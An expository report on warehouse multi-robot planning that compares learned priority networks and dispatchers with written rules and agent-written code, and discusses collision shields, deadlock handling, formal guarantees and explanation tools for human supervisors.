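A company can choose how many robots to run, and the best number depends on the planner. On the Symbotic-style layout, 120 robots finished about 1,357 jobs with the network and 985 with five random orders per round, which is where the 38% lead comes from. But 80 robots with random orders finished about 1,321, so a company using random orders could nearly match the network's result with 40 fewer robots.

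Zheng and colleagues made a fairer comparison by looking for each method's best fleet size and planning window. The table gives total jobs finished in 800 time steps, with the number of robots in brackets.

| Method | Amazon-style layout | Symbotic-style layout |
|---|---|---|
| Priority network | 3,364 (120) | 1,740 (100) |
| Random orders | 3,170 (120) | 1,611 (100) |
| WPPL | 3,132 (120) | 1,389 (120) |
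| RH-PBS | 2,343 (60) | 1,666 (80) |

The network's lead over its closest rival falls to about 6% on the Amazon-style layout, where that rival is random ordering, and 4% on the Symbotic-style layout, where it is RH-PBS. RH-PBS used twenty fewer robots, so the better buy would depend partly on what a robot costs. The 4% lead is also uncertain, since it amounts to 74 jobs and the reported spread in RH-PBS's results is plus or minus 105. Leads this small could still be worth having if Han Zheng is right that 2% or 3% matters in a giant warehouse.

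This second comparison omits longest-path-first, and the first put it at a disadvantage. The rule produces one order per round, while the network drew five and the software kept the best. If the network is also limited to one order, its lead on the Amazon-style layout shrinks to between 12% and 28%. On the Symbotic-style layout, the network leads by 2% with 80 robots and 9% with 120. With 100 robots the rule leads by about 5%, but results at that fleet size varied too much to show which is better.

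The longest-path-first rule also beat the best of five random orders at every fleet size on the Symbotic-style layout, but lost to it at every size on the Amazon-style one. Zheng and colleagues don't report the obvious next test, which would give the planner the longest-path-first order plus four slightly shuffled versions of it. A supervisor could follow the rule behind every order in that test.

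Tuning also favours the network, which had up to four days of training for each layout and fleet size. Zheng and colleagues describe tuning the written planners only by searching for good fleet sizes and windows. Recent work with coding agents suggests that fitting a written planner to one building can improve it a lot.

### Dispatch and the DeepFleet figure

GRAND, the learned dispatch system, also looks better or worse depending on the opponent. Its best-known result is a gain of about 10% over the dispatcher that won the 2024 League. Gaber and colleagues measured that gain on two mid-sized maps, and on their largest map it was 4.3%. They also compared GRAND with a plain written rule that assigns robots to jobs so that the total distance to the jobs is as short as possible. These are the jobs finished by 200 robots on one of the mid-sized maps:

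| Dispatcher | Robots keep their first job | Robots can switch jobs |
|---|---|---|
| League winner | 12,990 | 18,752 |
| Shortest total distance | 16,554 | 19,781 |
| GRAND | 17,916 | 20,752 |

GRAND leads the League winner by 38% in the first column and 11% in the second. The League lets robots switch until they reach their first stop, so the winning team probably designed its dispatcher with switching in mind, and the 38% is weak evidence of how good that dispatcher is. GRAND leads the shortest-distance rule by 8% and 5%. That rule takes one sentence to state, which makes it the more useful comparison for an overseer. But the rule is much slower to compute, and on a large floor it could use up time that the path planner needs.

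The League's more recent winners might be stronger. Eder and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the archives from competitions after 2024 were not yet public, so researchers were still comparing their methods with the 2024 entries.

The most prominent number for a learned system in real warehouses is still Amazon's claim that DeepFleet improves travel time by 10%. In its announcement, Amazon doesn't say how many buildings the figure covers, what software it compared DeepFleet with, or whether the figure is a measurement or a forecast. The wording shifts between what DeepFleet "will" do and what it is already doing. The research paper on the models tested only prediction, and Amazon does not appear to have published a method for the 10% figure anywhere else, so outsiders can't check it.

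Even if the figure is right, a 10% cut in driving time doesn't mean a 10% gain in throughput. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot's average job takes 100 seconds, 60 driving and 40 waiting at a station. Cutting the driving time by 10% shortens the job to 94 seconds, so the robot can do about 6% more jobs. If the pickers are already working as fast as they can, the extra robot time produces no more orders, though the company might be able to use fewer robots.

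### Cost maps, congestion formulas and decision trees

A guidance graph is a map that gives each move between neighbouring cells a weight, which can differ by direction. The planner then looks for the path with the lowest total weight instead of the shortest path. Suppose two aisles are each 20 cells long, and driving north has a weight of 1 per cell in aisle A and 1.5 in aisle B. The northbound total is 20 in A and 30 in B, so a robot will go up to nine cells out of its way to use A if each extra cell has a weight of 1. If the southbound weights are the reverse, the two aisles become almost one-way, even though no rule forbids either direction.

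Engineers can set these costs by hand, or software can tune them by running simulations. Either way, a supervisor can see from the finished map which way traffic should flow, and an engineer can add up the cost of any route. Nobody can tell from the map why a move costs 1.5 and not 1.3, because the only reason may be that the simulated fleet did better that way. Eder and colleagues report that WPPL's winning entry used a guidance graph, so a tuned map can be part of a strong planner. They also point out that tuning the map leaves the planning method unchanged, which limits what tuning can fix.

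A formula can respond to congestion more directly. Kato, Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Congestion Mitigation Path Planning for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Navigation in Dense Environments*, divide the floor into a coarse network of junctions and give each junction this cost:

cost = (f₁ + 1) × (f₂ + 1) × … − 1

Each *f* is the number of robots whose routes enter the junction from one direction. If 20 robots come from one side, the cost is 21 − 1 = 20. If ten come from each of two sides, it is 11 × 11 − 1 = 120, and if five come from each of four sides, it is 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 − 1 = 1,295. The software looks for routes that keep the total cost low, so it tends to send robots through a junction in the same direction or keep them apart. A simple step-by-step method called PIBT then handles the individual moves. It lets a robot pass its priority to one that is blocking it, so that the blocker moves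 out of the way.

On a simulated warehouse floor with 1,500 robots, the formula raised throughput by 58.1% over PIBT alone. On a map with unavoidable single-lane bottlenecks, it slightly reduced throughput, because the robots took longer routes and still had to queue.

The formula's 58.1% gain is over PIBT alone, a weak baseline, so it isn't directly comparable to the priority network's 25%. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the network beat PIBT by a similar margin, 50% to 59%, on the Amazon-style layout. The maps and fleet sizes were different, so these results don't show that the formula is as good as the network, but they do justify a direct comparison, which neither team reports. An engineer using the formula could identify the junction that made a route unfavorable and the robots that contributed to it, but could not realistically follow the full search for 1,500 robots.

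Written rules can also handle complications that these tests leave out, such as human workers. In *CARVS*, Li, Zhao and Zhang (2026) studied warehouses where robots stop in the aisles and wait for workers to load them. In some cases, these stops cut the output of existing written methods to less than 10% of their own best. Their dispatcher checks whether an assignment is still possible and swaps jobs between robots to reduce congestion. Neither the priority network nor GRAND was tested with workers in the aisles, so it's unclear how much of either system's lead would remain in such a warehouse.

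An older approach trains a network first and then turns it into something readable. VIPER, published in 2018, trains a decision tree to copy the network. It lets the tree act, records what the network would have done in the same situations, and retrains the tree with extra weight on situations where a mistake would badly hurt performance. A person can follow a small tree from one yes-or-no question to the next. MAVIPER extended the method to teams in 2022, but its tests used a few agents in simple simulated games. A tree that ranked a hundred robots from their full paths would need either an enormous number of questions or well-chosen summaries of the paths, such as how crowded each robot's surroundings are. Finding those summaries takes most of the effort, and once engineers have them, they may not need the network.

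### Code written by AI agents

Coding agents have largely overtaken that approach. One agent-written program is already in use in a warehouse, although it directs people, not robots. *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* (Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, 2026) describes a building in Poland where workers on electric trucks collect cartons from more than 17,700 locations. Google's AlphaEvolve started from the company's existing program and tested thousands of variations of it on data from 60 tours. It scored them mainly by distance travelled per pick, with penalties for mistakes such as overloading a truck or leaving old orders waiting. The best program improved routing efficiency by 10.4%. It builds each tour around a dense cluster of items, rejects unsuitable orders with a quick check, and simulates the distance only for the rest.

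Klimowicz works for FM Logistic and Nawalgaria for Google, so the account comes from the customer and the seller. Unlike the priority network, the program decides which orders belong in a tour and how to visit them. The score Klimowicz and Nawalgaria describe doesn't count time lost when trucks get in one another's way. The 10.4% figure is good evidence that agents can improve a working warehouse program, but weak evidence about robot traffic.

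Tang and colleagues had a coding agent adapt the same robot traffic planner six times to a floor modelled on an existing automated warehouse, with 100 robots that could each carry two loads. The starting planner finished 1.23 jobs per time step, and the agents' best versions finished between 1.50 and 1.97, a gain of 22% to 60%. The gains held up on twenty simulated runs that the agents had never seen. In the four attempts that used Anthropic's models, the agents made most of their progress in the first two hours.

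Part of the improvement came from fixing the original planner's faulty stopping test, which made it stop at the first plan it found and leave more than 99% of its one-second limit unused. Some of the agents' versions used over fifty times as much computing. The gains also depended on demand, because readable code can evidently be as specialised as a network, and the agents had tuned theirs for an even mix of incoming and outgoing goods. When 80% of the jobs were outgoing, the four versions from Anthropic's models were only 3% to 10% better than the original, and the two from OpenAI's models were 6% worse.

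Eder and colleagues compared their agent's program with stronger opponents, the top two entries from 2024. The agent took about 42 hours and $700 to write the program, which was for a small, cluttered League map.

| Robots on the map | Gain over the better entry |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7% |
| 200 | 11% |
| 400 | 11% |
| 700 | 7% |
| 800 | 35% |

The 35% comes from a floor that is almost completely full, since the map has only 819 open cells. The 7% to 11% range is a better guide to ordinary crowding. In a simulation of one of KNAPP's warehouses with 65 robots, another agent-written program completed 58.9% more orders per hour than KNAPP's software. It beat that software by even more on most of five other layouts, but KNAPP had not tuned its software for those.

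No published test has compared any of these agent-written programs with a neural network on the same floor. GRAND and the League program both beat entries by the same team, No Man's Sky, but on different maps, and GRAND replaced only the dispatcher while the League program also handled routing. The priority network and the code from Tang and colleagues both ran on Symbotic-style floors with 100 robots, but with different jobs, loading times and planners. So far, agent-written code looks at least competitive, so an overseer has good reason to ask a company for a same-floor comparison before accepting that the company needs a network.

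### Whether long code stays readable

Eder and colleagues call their policies fully transparent, but later warn that the code is "challenging for developers to audit or modify". Both descriptions are fair. Anyone with access can read every line and trace every decision, but the agent's score rewarded only performance, so it kept adding special cases that depended on one another, which made the code hard to audit or change. Eder and colleagues suggest penalising complicated code during the search, or having the agent tidy it up at intervals.

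The rules in Tang and colleagues' code vary in how easily a person can interpret them. One rule penalizes pickup points when another robot is already blocking the corridor in front of them. A supervisor could apply that rule from a map of the floor. Other versions of the program choose moves by simulating possible futures, so an engineer who wanted to know why a robot waited would have to rerun the simulations and compare the results. Even that might not work for one version, because it made new random choices after scoring a move, so the robots could do something it had never scored.

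Good performance didn't require the less readable kind of policy. The agent that reached 60% improved mainly through better rules for choosing moves, assigning jobs and keeping corridors clear, and got almost none of its gain from simulated futures. The agent that relied most heavily on simulated futures gained 43% and used more than four times as much planning time. Each setup was tried only once, so the difference could be luck. Even in the best version, 26% of the lines the agent added did nothing.

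## What a checked planner around the policy guarantees

When a checked planner or shield makes the final decision about each move, some of its guarantees hold regardless of the learned network's output. These guarantees are limited, because preventing collisions does not ensure that goods keep moving.

### Never colliding and eventually finishing

A safety property requires that a particular bad thing never happens, such as two robots entering the same cell. A liveness property requires that a good thing eventually happens, such as every job getting done. If a fleet breaks a safety property, a recording of the floor up to that moment proves it, but no recording can prove that a fleet has broken a liveness property, because an unfinished job might still get done later.

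Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. If the rule is that every job finishes within 30 minutes, a recording shows any breach at minute 30. An overseer will usually want the deadline version, but it is much harder to prove because whether it holds depends on how many robots and jobs are on the floor.

A fleet can avoid every collision and still never finish a job. For example, four robots might stand in a ring, each needing to move into the next one's cell, with shelves blocking every other way out. A repair program checks the robots one at a time and lets a robot move only if its next cell is empty. All four next cells are occupied, so the program makes every robot wait. At the next step the robots are in the same cells with the same goals, so the program makes the same decisions again, and the robots never move.

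If all four robots moved at the same instant, the ring would turn by one cell without a collision, but a program that lets a robot enter a cell only if it is already empty never finds that move.

Preventing collisions is comparatively easy in these models because the robots start in different cells and stay in different cells if they all wait. A shield can always make them wait, but no equally simple action guarantees progress.

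### Stopping one of two robots

The simplest shield works one time step at a time. Each robot's policy proposes a move, and the shield checks for robots that would enter the same cell or trade places. It lets one of them go and makes the other wait. The waiting robot may now be in a third robot's way, so the shield makes that one wait too, and so on until no conflicts remain. If five robots are driving nose to tail and the first has to wait for cross traffic, all five lose a time step.

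Some learned policies need this help constantly. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* gives collision counts for a policy on a simulated warehouse map, where the simulator turned colliding moves into waits. There were about five collisions per run with 32 robots and 1,175 with 192 robots. Runs lasted at most 128 steps, so the larger fleet averaged at least nine collisions per step. All 192 robots still reached their goals in 94% of runs.

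Better training can't remove all these conflicts if each robot makes its final choice separately. Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Decentralized Master-Mind* and illustrated it with two robots that meet at a one-lane corridor. Either can go first, as long as the other waits. A policy that has learned both solutions gives each robot a 50% chance of going. If the robots choose independently, they both go and collide a quarter of the time, and both wait another quarter. The shield replaces the collision with a wait, but it doesn't keep both robots from waiting.

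In Vyaltsev and colleagues' policy, robots exchange tentative choices several times before they move. Exactly one robot proceeded in 94.8% of samples with four exchanges and in 99.9% with twelve. A warehouse floor with thousands of such encounters between robots a day would still need a shield for the remaining 0.1%.

### Passing priority to the robot in the way

Priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT) can move robots out of the way as well as stop them. Each robot has a priority and a list of possible next moves, ranked from best to worst. In ordinary PIBT, the best move is the one that brings the robot closest to its goal.

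Suppose robot A has the highest priority and its first choice is cell 2, where robot B is standing. A reserves the cell, and B inherits A's priority, so B has to choose its move next. B may not trade places with A. B's first choice is cell 3, but robot C is there, so C inherits the priority. Cell 3 is a dead end whose only exit is cell 2, which A has reserved, so C has to stay. The software then backtracks to B, whose second choice is an empty side bay. B moves into the bay and A moves into cell 2. Without the bay, B would have to stay as well, and A would try the next move on its list.

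The same procedure frees the four robots in the ring. Robot 1 reserves robot 2's cell, and the priority passes to robot 2, then robot 3, then robot 4. Robot 4 can reserve the cell that robot 1 is about to leave, so all four move at once.

PIBT's developers proved that every robot eventually reaches its goal, provided that any two neighbouring cells lie on a loop. On such a floor, the top-priority robot always gets its first choice of next cell, so it moves closer to its goal at every step. When it arrives, its priority drops and another robot takes over. The proof doesn't cover floors with dead-end aisles, and Jain and colleagues warn that PIBT on its own often leads to deadlock or livelock. PIBT can also be very slow. Zheng and colleagues found that, with 120 robots on the Symbotic-style layout, it finished 2.7 jobs per robot, compared with 11.3 for their priority network.

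Engineers turn PIBT into a shield by having a network rank each robot's moves, instead of ranking them by distance to the robot's goal. This still prevents collisions, but the proof that robots make progress no longer holds, because the highest-priority robot's first choice may now lead away from its goal.

The shield still helps a great deal in practice. *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* uses the same 2,800 problems to compare several policies that choose each robot's next move directly. A run succeeded if every robot reached its goal within 128 steps.

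| Policy | Success without the PIBT-based shield | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| HMAGAT | 37.4% | 80.1% |
| MAPF-GPT-DDG | 55.0% | 80.2% |
| ReCAT (larger version) | 85.6% | 94.9% |

Without the shield, MAPF-GPT-DDG solved far more problems than HMAGAT, but with it the two were level. The shielded results therefore don't show how much worse HMAGAT performs on its own.

### When the shield overrules the policy

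Overruling a policy can also worsen its performance. MAPF-GPT-85M, a larger relative of MAPF-GPT-DDG, takes each robot's last few actions as part of its input. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* reports that the model performed worse with the PIBT-based shield than without it in mazes with few robots.

A possible explanation, which the researchers proposed but did not test, is that the shield puts the policy in situations that never occurred in training. For example, if the network chooses to drive right three times and the shield makes the robot wait each time, the robot's record now contains three waits at a spot where every robot in the training data drove on. The network was not trained on records like this, so its next choice may be poor, which gives the shield more to overrule.

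One remedy would be to train the policy with the shield running. The ReCAT policies were partly trained this way, with the PIBT-based shield active during their reinforcement learning. The priority network is probably less exposed to the problem, because its planner and repair step ran throughout training and its input contains no record of past moves.

### How often the repair step has to act

The priority network needs neither of these shields because it has its own planner and repair step. If the planner finds no path for a robot, it gives that robot its shortest path, ignoring the other robots, so the plan may contain collisions.

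The repair step then removes the collisions by adding waits, one time step at a time. Zheng and colleagues call this "purely a safety repair" and illustrate its limits with a ring of robots like the one above.

With 120 robots, the order the software chose needed repair in 60% of planning rounds on the Amazon-style layout and 97% on the Symbotic-style one. The table compares learned orders with random ones, with five candidates per round for both.

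| Robots | Amazon-style, random | Amazon-style, learned | Symbotic-style, random | Symbotic-style, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8.1% | 7.8% | 83% | 34% |
| 100 | 39% | 28% | 97% | 84% |
| 120 | 88% | 60% | 99% | 97% |

These figures are the percentage of rounds in which at least one robot got no path. If each of 120 robots independently had a 3% chance of getting no path, at least one would fail in about 97% of rounds, but only three or four would fail in a typical round. Under the same assumption of independence, a rate of 60% would mean an average of about one failure per round. Real failures probably come in clusters, because a jam traps several robots at once. When a robot gets no path, the software keeps the order and the plan, and adds waits.

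On the Symbotic-style layout with 120 robots, the fleet finished 38% more jobs with the learned orders than with the random ones, even though the learned orders needed repair almost as often. Both versions used the same planner and the same repair step, so the extra jobs must have come from the orders, and the repair step alone did not determine how the fleet performed.

On that floor, the final plan in nearly every round also depended on a repair routine that takes robots in random order and ignores progress, so it would be too reassuring to say that the planner decides the moves and the network merely advises it. A safety assessor who wants to rule out collisions between robots can concentrate on the planner and the repair step, because if their code is correct, no priority order can result in a colliding plan. Jams are affected by the network, the planner and the repair step, and none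 of the three guarantees that they will clear. An engineer could at least log how many robots lack a path in each round, since a rising number would give early warning of trouble that collision records would not show.

### Shields built from a written rule

A program can detect a collision by comparing the robots' next cells, but other rules require it to look further ahead. Shield synthesis builds a shield automatically from a written rule and a model of the floor.

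Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements that use words such as "always" and "until". Software turns the rule into a monitor, a program that follows events and enters a bad state as soon as the robots break the rule. The software then lists every combination of floor situation and monitor state, and crosses out those in which the monitor is in a bad state. It also crosses out every combination from which no available move is certain to avoid those already crossed out, and repeats this step until it finds no more to cross out. The shield permits only moves that keep the fleet within the remaining combinations.

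Suppose a heavily loaded robot needs one extra cell to stop, and another robot is parked in cell 5. The first pass rules out cell 5. The second rules out cell 4 at full speed, because braking there still carries the robot into cell 5. Cell 3 at full speed remains allowed, since a robot that brakes there stops in cell 4. The shield therefore makes the robot brake in cell 3, two cells before the parked robot.

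Building a separate shield for each robot is harder. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) give a minimal example in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It works like a crossing that two robots must not enter together. A central shield forbids only both robots entering at once. Separate shields have to be safe whatever the other robot does, so each always keeps its own robot out and neither can cross.

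The solution is a contract made up of one promise per robot. If robot 2 promises to stay out of the crossing, robot 1's shield can let robot 1 in. The software checks that the promises together imply the overall rule, and that the robots can keep all of them from the starting position onwards. It checks the whole set at once because each promise may depend on the others.

Adalat and colleagues tried this on a simulated warehouse with two robots. The rule was that an unloaded robot directly in front of one carrying a requested shelf in the delivery queue had to be out of that cell after the next move. Ordinary per-robot shields could not enforce this, because whether the unloaded robot gets clear depends on what the carrier does in the same step. None of the unloaded robot's moves was safe against every possible move by the carrier, so its shield could leave it with no permitted moves. The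 contract method avoided the problem by letting each robot's shield rely on the other robot's guarantee.

The queue rule is useful in a warehouse because it is formally a safety property but also helps keep goods moving. It does not guarantee that the carrier ever delivers its shelf. The method also needs a finite model that is exact in every respect the rule depends on, and the number of possible situations grows very rapidly with fleet size. A hundred robots on the Amazon-style layout can be arranged in more than 10^200 ways. Even in the small test problems, the software examined up to 12,001 candidate contracts and approved at most 390.

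Training then picked the approved contract that earned the most reward. This choice couldn't break the rule because every candidate had already passed the check. However, the proof assumes that the robots change contracts only when the simulation resets, so a warehouse that runs around the clock would have to keep one contract or switch at a safe moment.

Contracts matter most for robots that choose their own moves. A central planner like the one in the priority system compares all the robots' moves together, so it doesn't have to assume that any robot will make the worst possible move.

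### Getting stuck robots moving again

Collision shields don't prevent deadlock, so some systems watch for deadlock and switch the network off where the network seems to be causing trouble. Jain and colleagues do this inside LaCAM, a planner that searches through possible arrangements of the whole fleet and uses PIBT to generate each next arrangement. A network normally ranks the robots' moves. The software flags a robot as possibly stuck if it has not reached its goal and is in the same cell, with the same neighbours, as in one of the last few steps. The search then returns to the earlier arrangement and ranks that robot's moves by distance instead.

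Jain and colleagues proved that this search is complete, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. The proof holds however bad the network is, because the network's ranking only changes the order in which the search tries arrangements. This is a liveness guarantee, but it covers only one-shot problems with fixed goals, not a warehouse's stream of new jobs. It also sets no useful time limit, so the search could still be running when the robots need their next move.

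The test for being stuck can also raise false alarms. A robot that is sensibly waiting for two others to pass may stay in the same cell with the same neighbours for several steps. Overruling it could prevent the kind of useful waiting that makes a learned policy worth having. In the tests, removing the check made the plans worse on crowded maps, so the check did more good than harm there.

Vyaltsev and colleagues added a different safeguard to the PIBT-based shield. If the shield is about to put the whole fleet into an arrangement that has occurred before, the software temporarily forbids one of the moves responsible and requests another arrangement. With the shield and this safeguard, one of their policies solved 1,598 of 1,600 one-shot benchmark problems, which is an excellent result but not a proof. The safeguard may work less well in a lifelong setting. If ten robots are deadlocked in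 one aisle while hundreds of others carry on working, the arrangement of the whole fleet may never repeat, so the software would not detect the deadlock. The check used by Jain and colleagues could detect it because it covers one robot and its neighbours rather than the whole fleet.

### Proofs about the network itself

All these guarantees come from the software around the network. Proving something about the network itself is harder. No priority order can cause a collision, so a useful proof about a priority network would have to show that its orders never lead to a lasting jam. That proof would have to cover the network, the planner, the repair step and the floor together over many rounds.

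The network also draws the robots' order at random, using a softmax formula that gives every remaining robot some chance of coming next, so any order is possible. A worst-case guarantee therefore can't be stronger for the trained network than for random orders. Engineers could make the network always pick the highest-scoring robot, or settle for a guarantee about probabilities.

Researchers have verified networks that do simpler tasks. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that proved properties of networks designed for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had five inputs and 300 simple units. They proved, for example, that for inputs within set ranges, a network would never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Later tools can handle much larger networks, but they mostly check local properties, such as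 whether a small change to one input could change the output.

The priority network's possible outputs are hard to determine because it takes in a hundred paths instead of five numbers and its attention operations multiply computed values by one another. Zheng and colleagues evaluated it in simulation and offered no formal proof about it. The theorems from Jain and colleagues and from Adalat and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they hold for any network.

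### Discrete steps and exact execution

Every guarantee described here applies to a model in which time advances in equal steps, every robot is exactly where the software records it, and every robot completes each move. Real robots turn at different speeds, slip and lose their connection.

Tests on three small wheeled robots in a maze, described in *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, show what it takes to make real robots move as the model assumes. The researchers split each step in two, so that the robots first turned to face their next cell, waited until all of them had finished, and then drove forward together. They also deleted the other robots from the map each robot used to avoid obstacles, because otherwise a robot would have steered around a neighbour that was due to move out of the way. This left only the plan to keep the robots apart. If one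 had stalled halfway through a move, the robot behind it would not have had it on its map to avoid.

Waiting for every robot works in a fleet of three but scales badly. If each robot has a 1% chance of being late in any step, about 3% of steps are late with three robots, and almost every step is late with 1,000.

A common alternative keeps the order in which robots pass through each cell and ignores the planned times. If robot 12 is due in cell 413 before robot 30, robot 30 waits until robot 12 has passed through. A late robot then delays other robots instead of colliding with them. But the four robots in the ring can no longer all move at once, because each has to wait for the robot ahead to leave its cell. A plan that was free of deadlock in the model could therefore deadlock on the floor unless the planner rules out such moves in advance.

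The shield also has to finish before the robots need to move. For one of the policies in *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, the network took 6 milliseconds per step with 1,000 robots, and adding the PIBT-based shield brought the total to 80 milliseconds. With 100,000 robots, the shield raised the total from 0.6 seconds to 7.4 seconds. That shield was written in Python, and a version in a faster language would take much less time, but a company would need to measure the shield's speed in its own warehouse at the busiest hour.

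These models do not include people or dropped boxes, so sensors, brakes and fences have to keep the robots from hitting them.

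## Whether explanations help the people in charge

A checked planner can keep two robots from colliding, but a supervisor still has to judge whether a robot that has stood still for two minutes is waiting sensibly or is stuck. The supervisor might ask why it is waiting, why it didn't take another route, what it will do next, or whether the current plan is safe. Researchers have built tools that try to answer all of these questions and have tested some of the tools on people. The participants came mostly from universities and usually dealt with three or four simulated robots.

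### What overseers want to know

Brandao and colleagues collected more than twenty kinds of "why" question from path-planning experts and earlier research. Some concern a single moment, such as why one robot waited for another, and others concern a pattern, such as why the same robot always goes first. The warehouse experts expected different people to need different answers. Engineers on site may have to repair a robot or close an aisle at short notice, so they need to know what to change. Floor designers want to know which corridor or packing station to move.

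The experts said that a jam often starts with one event, such as a robot blocking a path or driving against the flow, and then spreads. A good explanation would identify that event instead of describing every robot caught in the jam. Identifying it is hard even for experts when a fleet has hundreds of robots, and some admitted that they don't always have "good intuition for what a good solution looks like".

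One expert, who worked on mining and transport, doubted that explanations were the most urgent need where people work beside robots. It might be better if robots moved in ways people expect, so that nobody needed an explanation. This reasoning favors simple traffic rules over a policy that clears jams by making robots drive away from their goals.

### Checking a plan by eye

In some industries, such as air-traffic control, a person has to approve a plan before anything moves. To make that check easier, *Explainable Multi Agent Path Finding* (Almagor and Lahijanian, 2020) proposed plan segmentation, which divides a plan into pictures in which no two robots' paths cross. MAPS-X uses this method. Kottinger and colleagues point out that people detect crossing lines very early in visual processing, so a supervisor can see almost at once that the paths in a picture do not cross.

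In this invented plan, letters mark the columns of a grid and numbers mark the rows. Robot 12 drives along row 3, and the other two robots wait to cross behind it.

| Step | Robot 12 | Robot 30 | Robot 77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A3 | C1 | E6 |
| 2 | B3 | C2 | E5 |
| 3 | C3 | C2 | E4 |
| 4 | D3 | C2 | E4 |
| 5 | E3 | C3 | E4 |
| 6 | F3 | C4 | E4 |
| 7 | G3 | C5 | E3 |
| 8 | H3 | C5 | E2 |

The software starts the first picture at step 1 and keeps adding steps until two paths would meet. At step 5, robot 30 enters C3, which robot 12 used at step 3, so the first picture ends at step 4 and a second begins. At step 7, robot 77 enters E3, which robot 12 used at step 5, so a third picture begins. The plan needs three pictures, covering steps 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8.

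If robot 30 waited one more step before entering C3, two pictures would be enough. The first would cover steps 1–5, when robot 12 passes both crossings, and the second would cover steps 6–8, when the other robots cross. The plan would be easier to check, but robot 30 would arrive a step later.

Dividing a finished plan into the fewest pictures is easy, because extending each picture as far as possible always achieves this. Finding a plan that needs no more than a given number of pictures is much harder. Almagor and Lahijanian proved that this problem is NP-hard even for two robots, with the difficulty coming from the size of the map. Ordinary path finding for two robots doesn't have this difficulty. Here, the planner must track every cell the robots have used in the current picture, as well as where they are now.

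Kottinger and colleagues added the limit on the number of pictures to conflict-based search, which normally bars robots from cells only to prevent collisions. Their fastest version took about as long as the ordinary method and produced plans that needed far fewer pictures. However, it can fail to find a plan even when one exists.

Segmentation suits open spaces better than warehouse aisles. When one robot drives directly behind another, each step takes it into the cell the other has just left, so every step needs its own picture. A person also has no time to approve each plan if the fleet replans every few seconds, and a program can check for collisions faster and more reliably. The pictures would probably be more useful to an investigator studying a few robots after an incident, but they would show only that a plan was safe, not why the policy chose it.

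### Asking why the robot didn't do something else

People who ask why the robots did something usually have an alternative in mind, such as robot 30 waiting instead of robot 12. A contrastive explanation compares what the robots did with that alternative, which researchers call the foil.

*Explanation Generation for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Path Finding with Optimal Resource Utilization* (Bogatarkan and Erdem, 2020) describes a tool that explains plans for simulated warehouse robots, which have to recharge and slow down in some areas. It handles 14 types of question about waiting, charging, routes and problems that have no solution. If an engineer asks why robot 12 waits in cell 413, the software forbids that wait and looks for another plan. If it finds one, it reports that the robot doesn't have to wait there and shows the alternative. Otherwise, it allows plans that break other rules, looks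 for the one with the lowest penalty, and gives the broken rules as the explanation. For example, without the wait, robot 12 would have collided with robot 30, or its battery would have run out.

The first kind of answer is useful because it can show that a plan is poor instead of justifying it, but it can take a long time to produce. With four robots on a 22-by-22 grid, one question about the length of a route took 31 seconds. When the software allowed rules to be broken from the start, the same question took 2,249 seconds, or about 37 minutes. A supervisor could use such a tool to review a jam the next day, but probably not to deal with one in progress.

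Brandao and colleagues tried explanations based on priority. Their software gives each robot a weight and looks for the lowest weight at which a robot would get the route the user expected. It might find, for example, that robot 12 would take the other aisle if its weight were above 3. Experts who saw examples complained that the explanation focused on one robot and ignored the effects on the others.

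With the priority network, this approach could show how far up the order robot 12 would have to move to get that route. Some of the experts also suggested running many simulations in parallel under different conditions. If those runs covered several hundred steps, they could show whether letting robot 12 go first tends to cause a jam later, which a comparison over one 20-step plan can't show. That could help a supervisor judge whether the network's choice was good.

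### Finding faults with contrastive explanations

*CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether contrastive explanations helped people correct a faulty plan. The 22 participants worked with four simulated emergency vehicles and seven tasks. In four of the six scenarios, the researchers put five errors into the planning data, such as the wrong speed for a fire truck. Participants could propose a different assignment of vehicles, read an explanation of how it compared with the original, and correct the data.

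Half the participants got the new explanations, which compared the vehicles' capabilities and travel times in words, and the other half got tables from an earlier method. People given the new explanations fixed 62.7% of the errors, compared with 29.5% for those given the tables. They also made fewer unnecessary changes, averaging 1.3 compared with 5.2 for the table group.

However, the new explanations didn't make people better at judging whether the finished plan was correct. People who used them were right 18.2% of the time, compared with 22.7% for people who used the tables. In the group with tables, every faulty scenario still had at least one error at the end, so a wrong judgment there meant accepting a faulty plan as sound. Schneider and colleagues note that neither method was designed to show whether a whole plan was good. This is a serious limitation in a warehouse, where an engineer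 who has fixed three faults may release the fleet with two more still in place.

In this experiment, the errors were in data that people had entered, and people had written the planner by hand. An engineer who finds a wrong speed can correct it, but a neural network that ranks robots badly has no equivalent entry to correct.

### Summaries and answers drawn from learned policies

In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Boggess, Kraus and Feng ran each trained policy many times and described every situation with yes-or-no features chosen by people, such as whether a robot had detected a victim in a search-and-rescue task. Their software counted how often each situation led to another, found the most probable sequence of events, and summarised it in a chart showing which robots completed which tasks, and in what order.

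People can also ask the software three types of question: under what conditions robots do something ("when"), what was missing when they didn't ("why not"), and what they are likely to do in a given situation ("what"). To answer a "when" question, the software separates the situations in which the robots took the action from those in which they didn't, then finds the shortest logical rule that distinguishes the two groups.

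For example, the records might show that robot 12 waits whenever the cell ahead is occupied and drives on whenever it is free, whether or not the robot is carrying a pod. The shortest rule is that robot 12 waits when the cell ahead is occupied, which leaves out the pod because carrying one makes no difference.

In the worst case, each extra feature roughly triples the work of finding the shortest rule, so Boggess and colleagues kept only the robots and features that people had marked as relevant to the question. The software then answered a "when" question about 19 simulated warehouse robots in about four seconds, whereas it had failed to finish within an hour without this filter.

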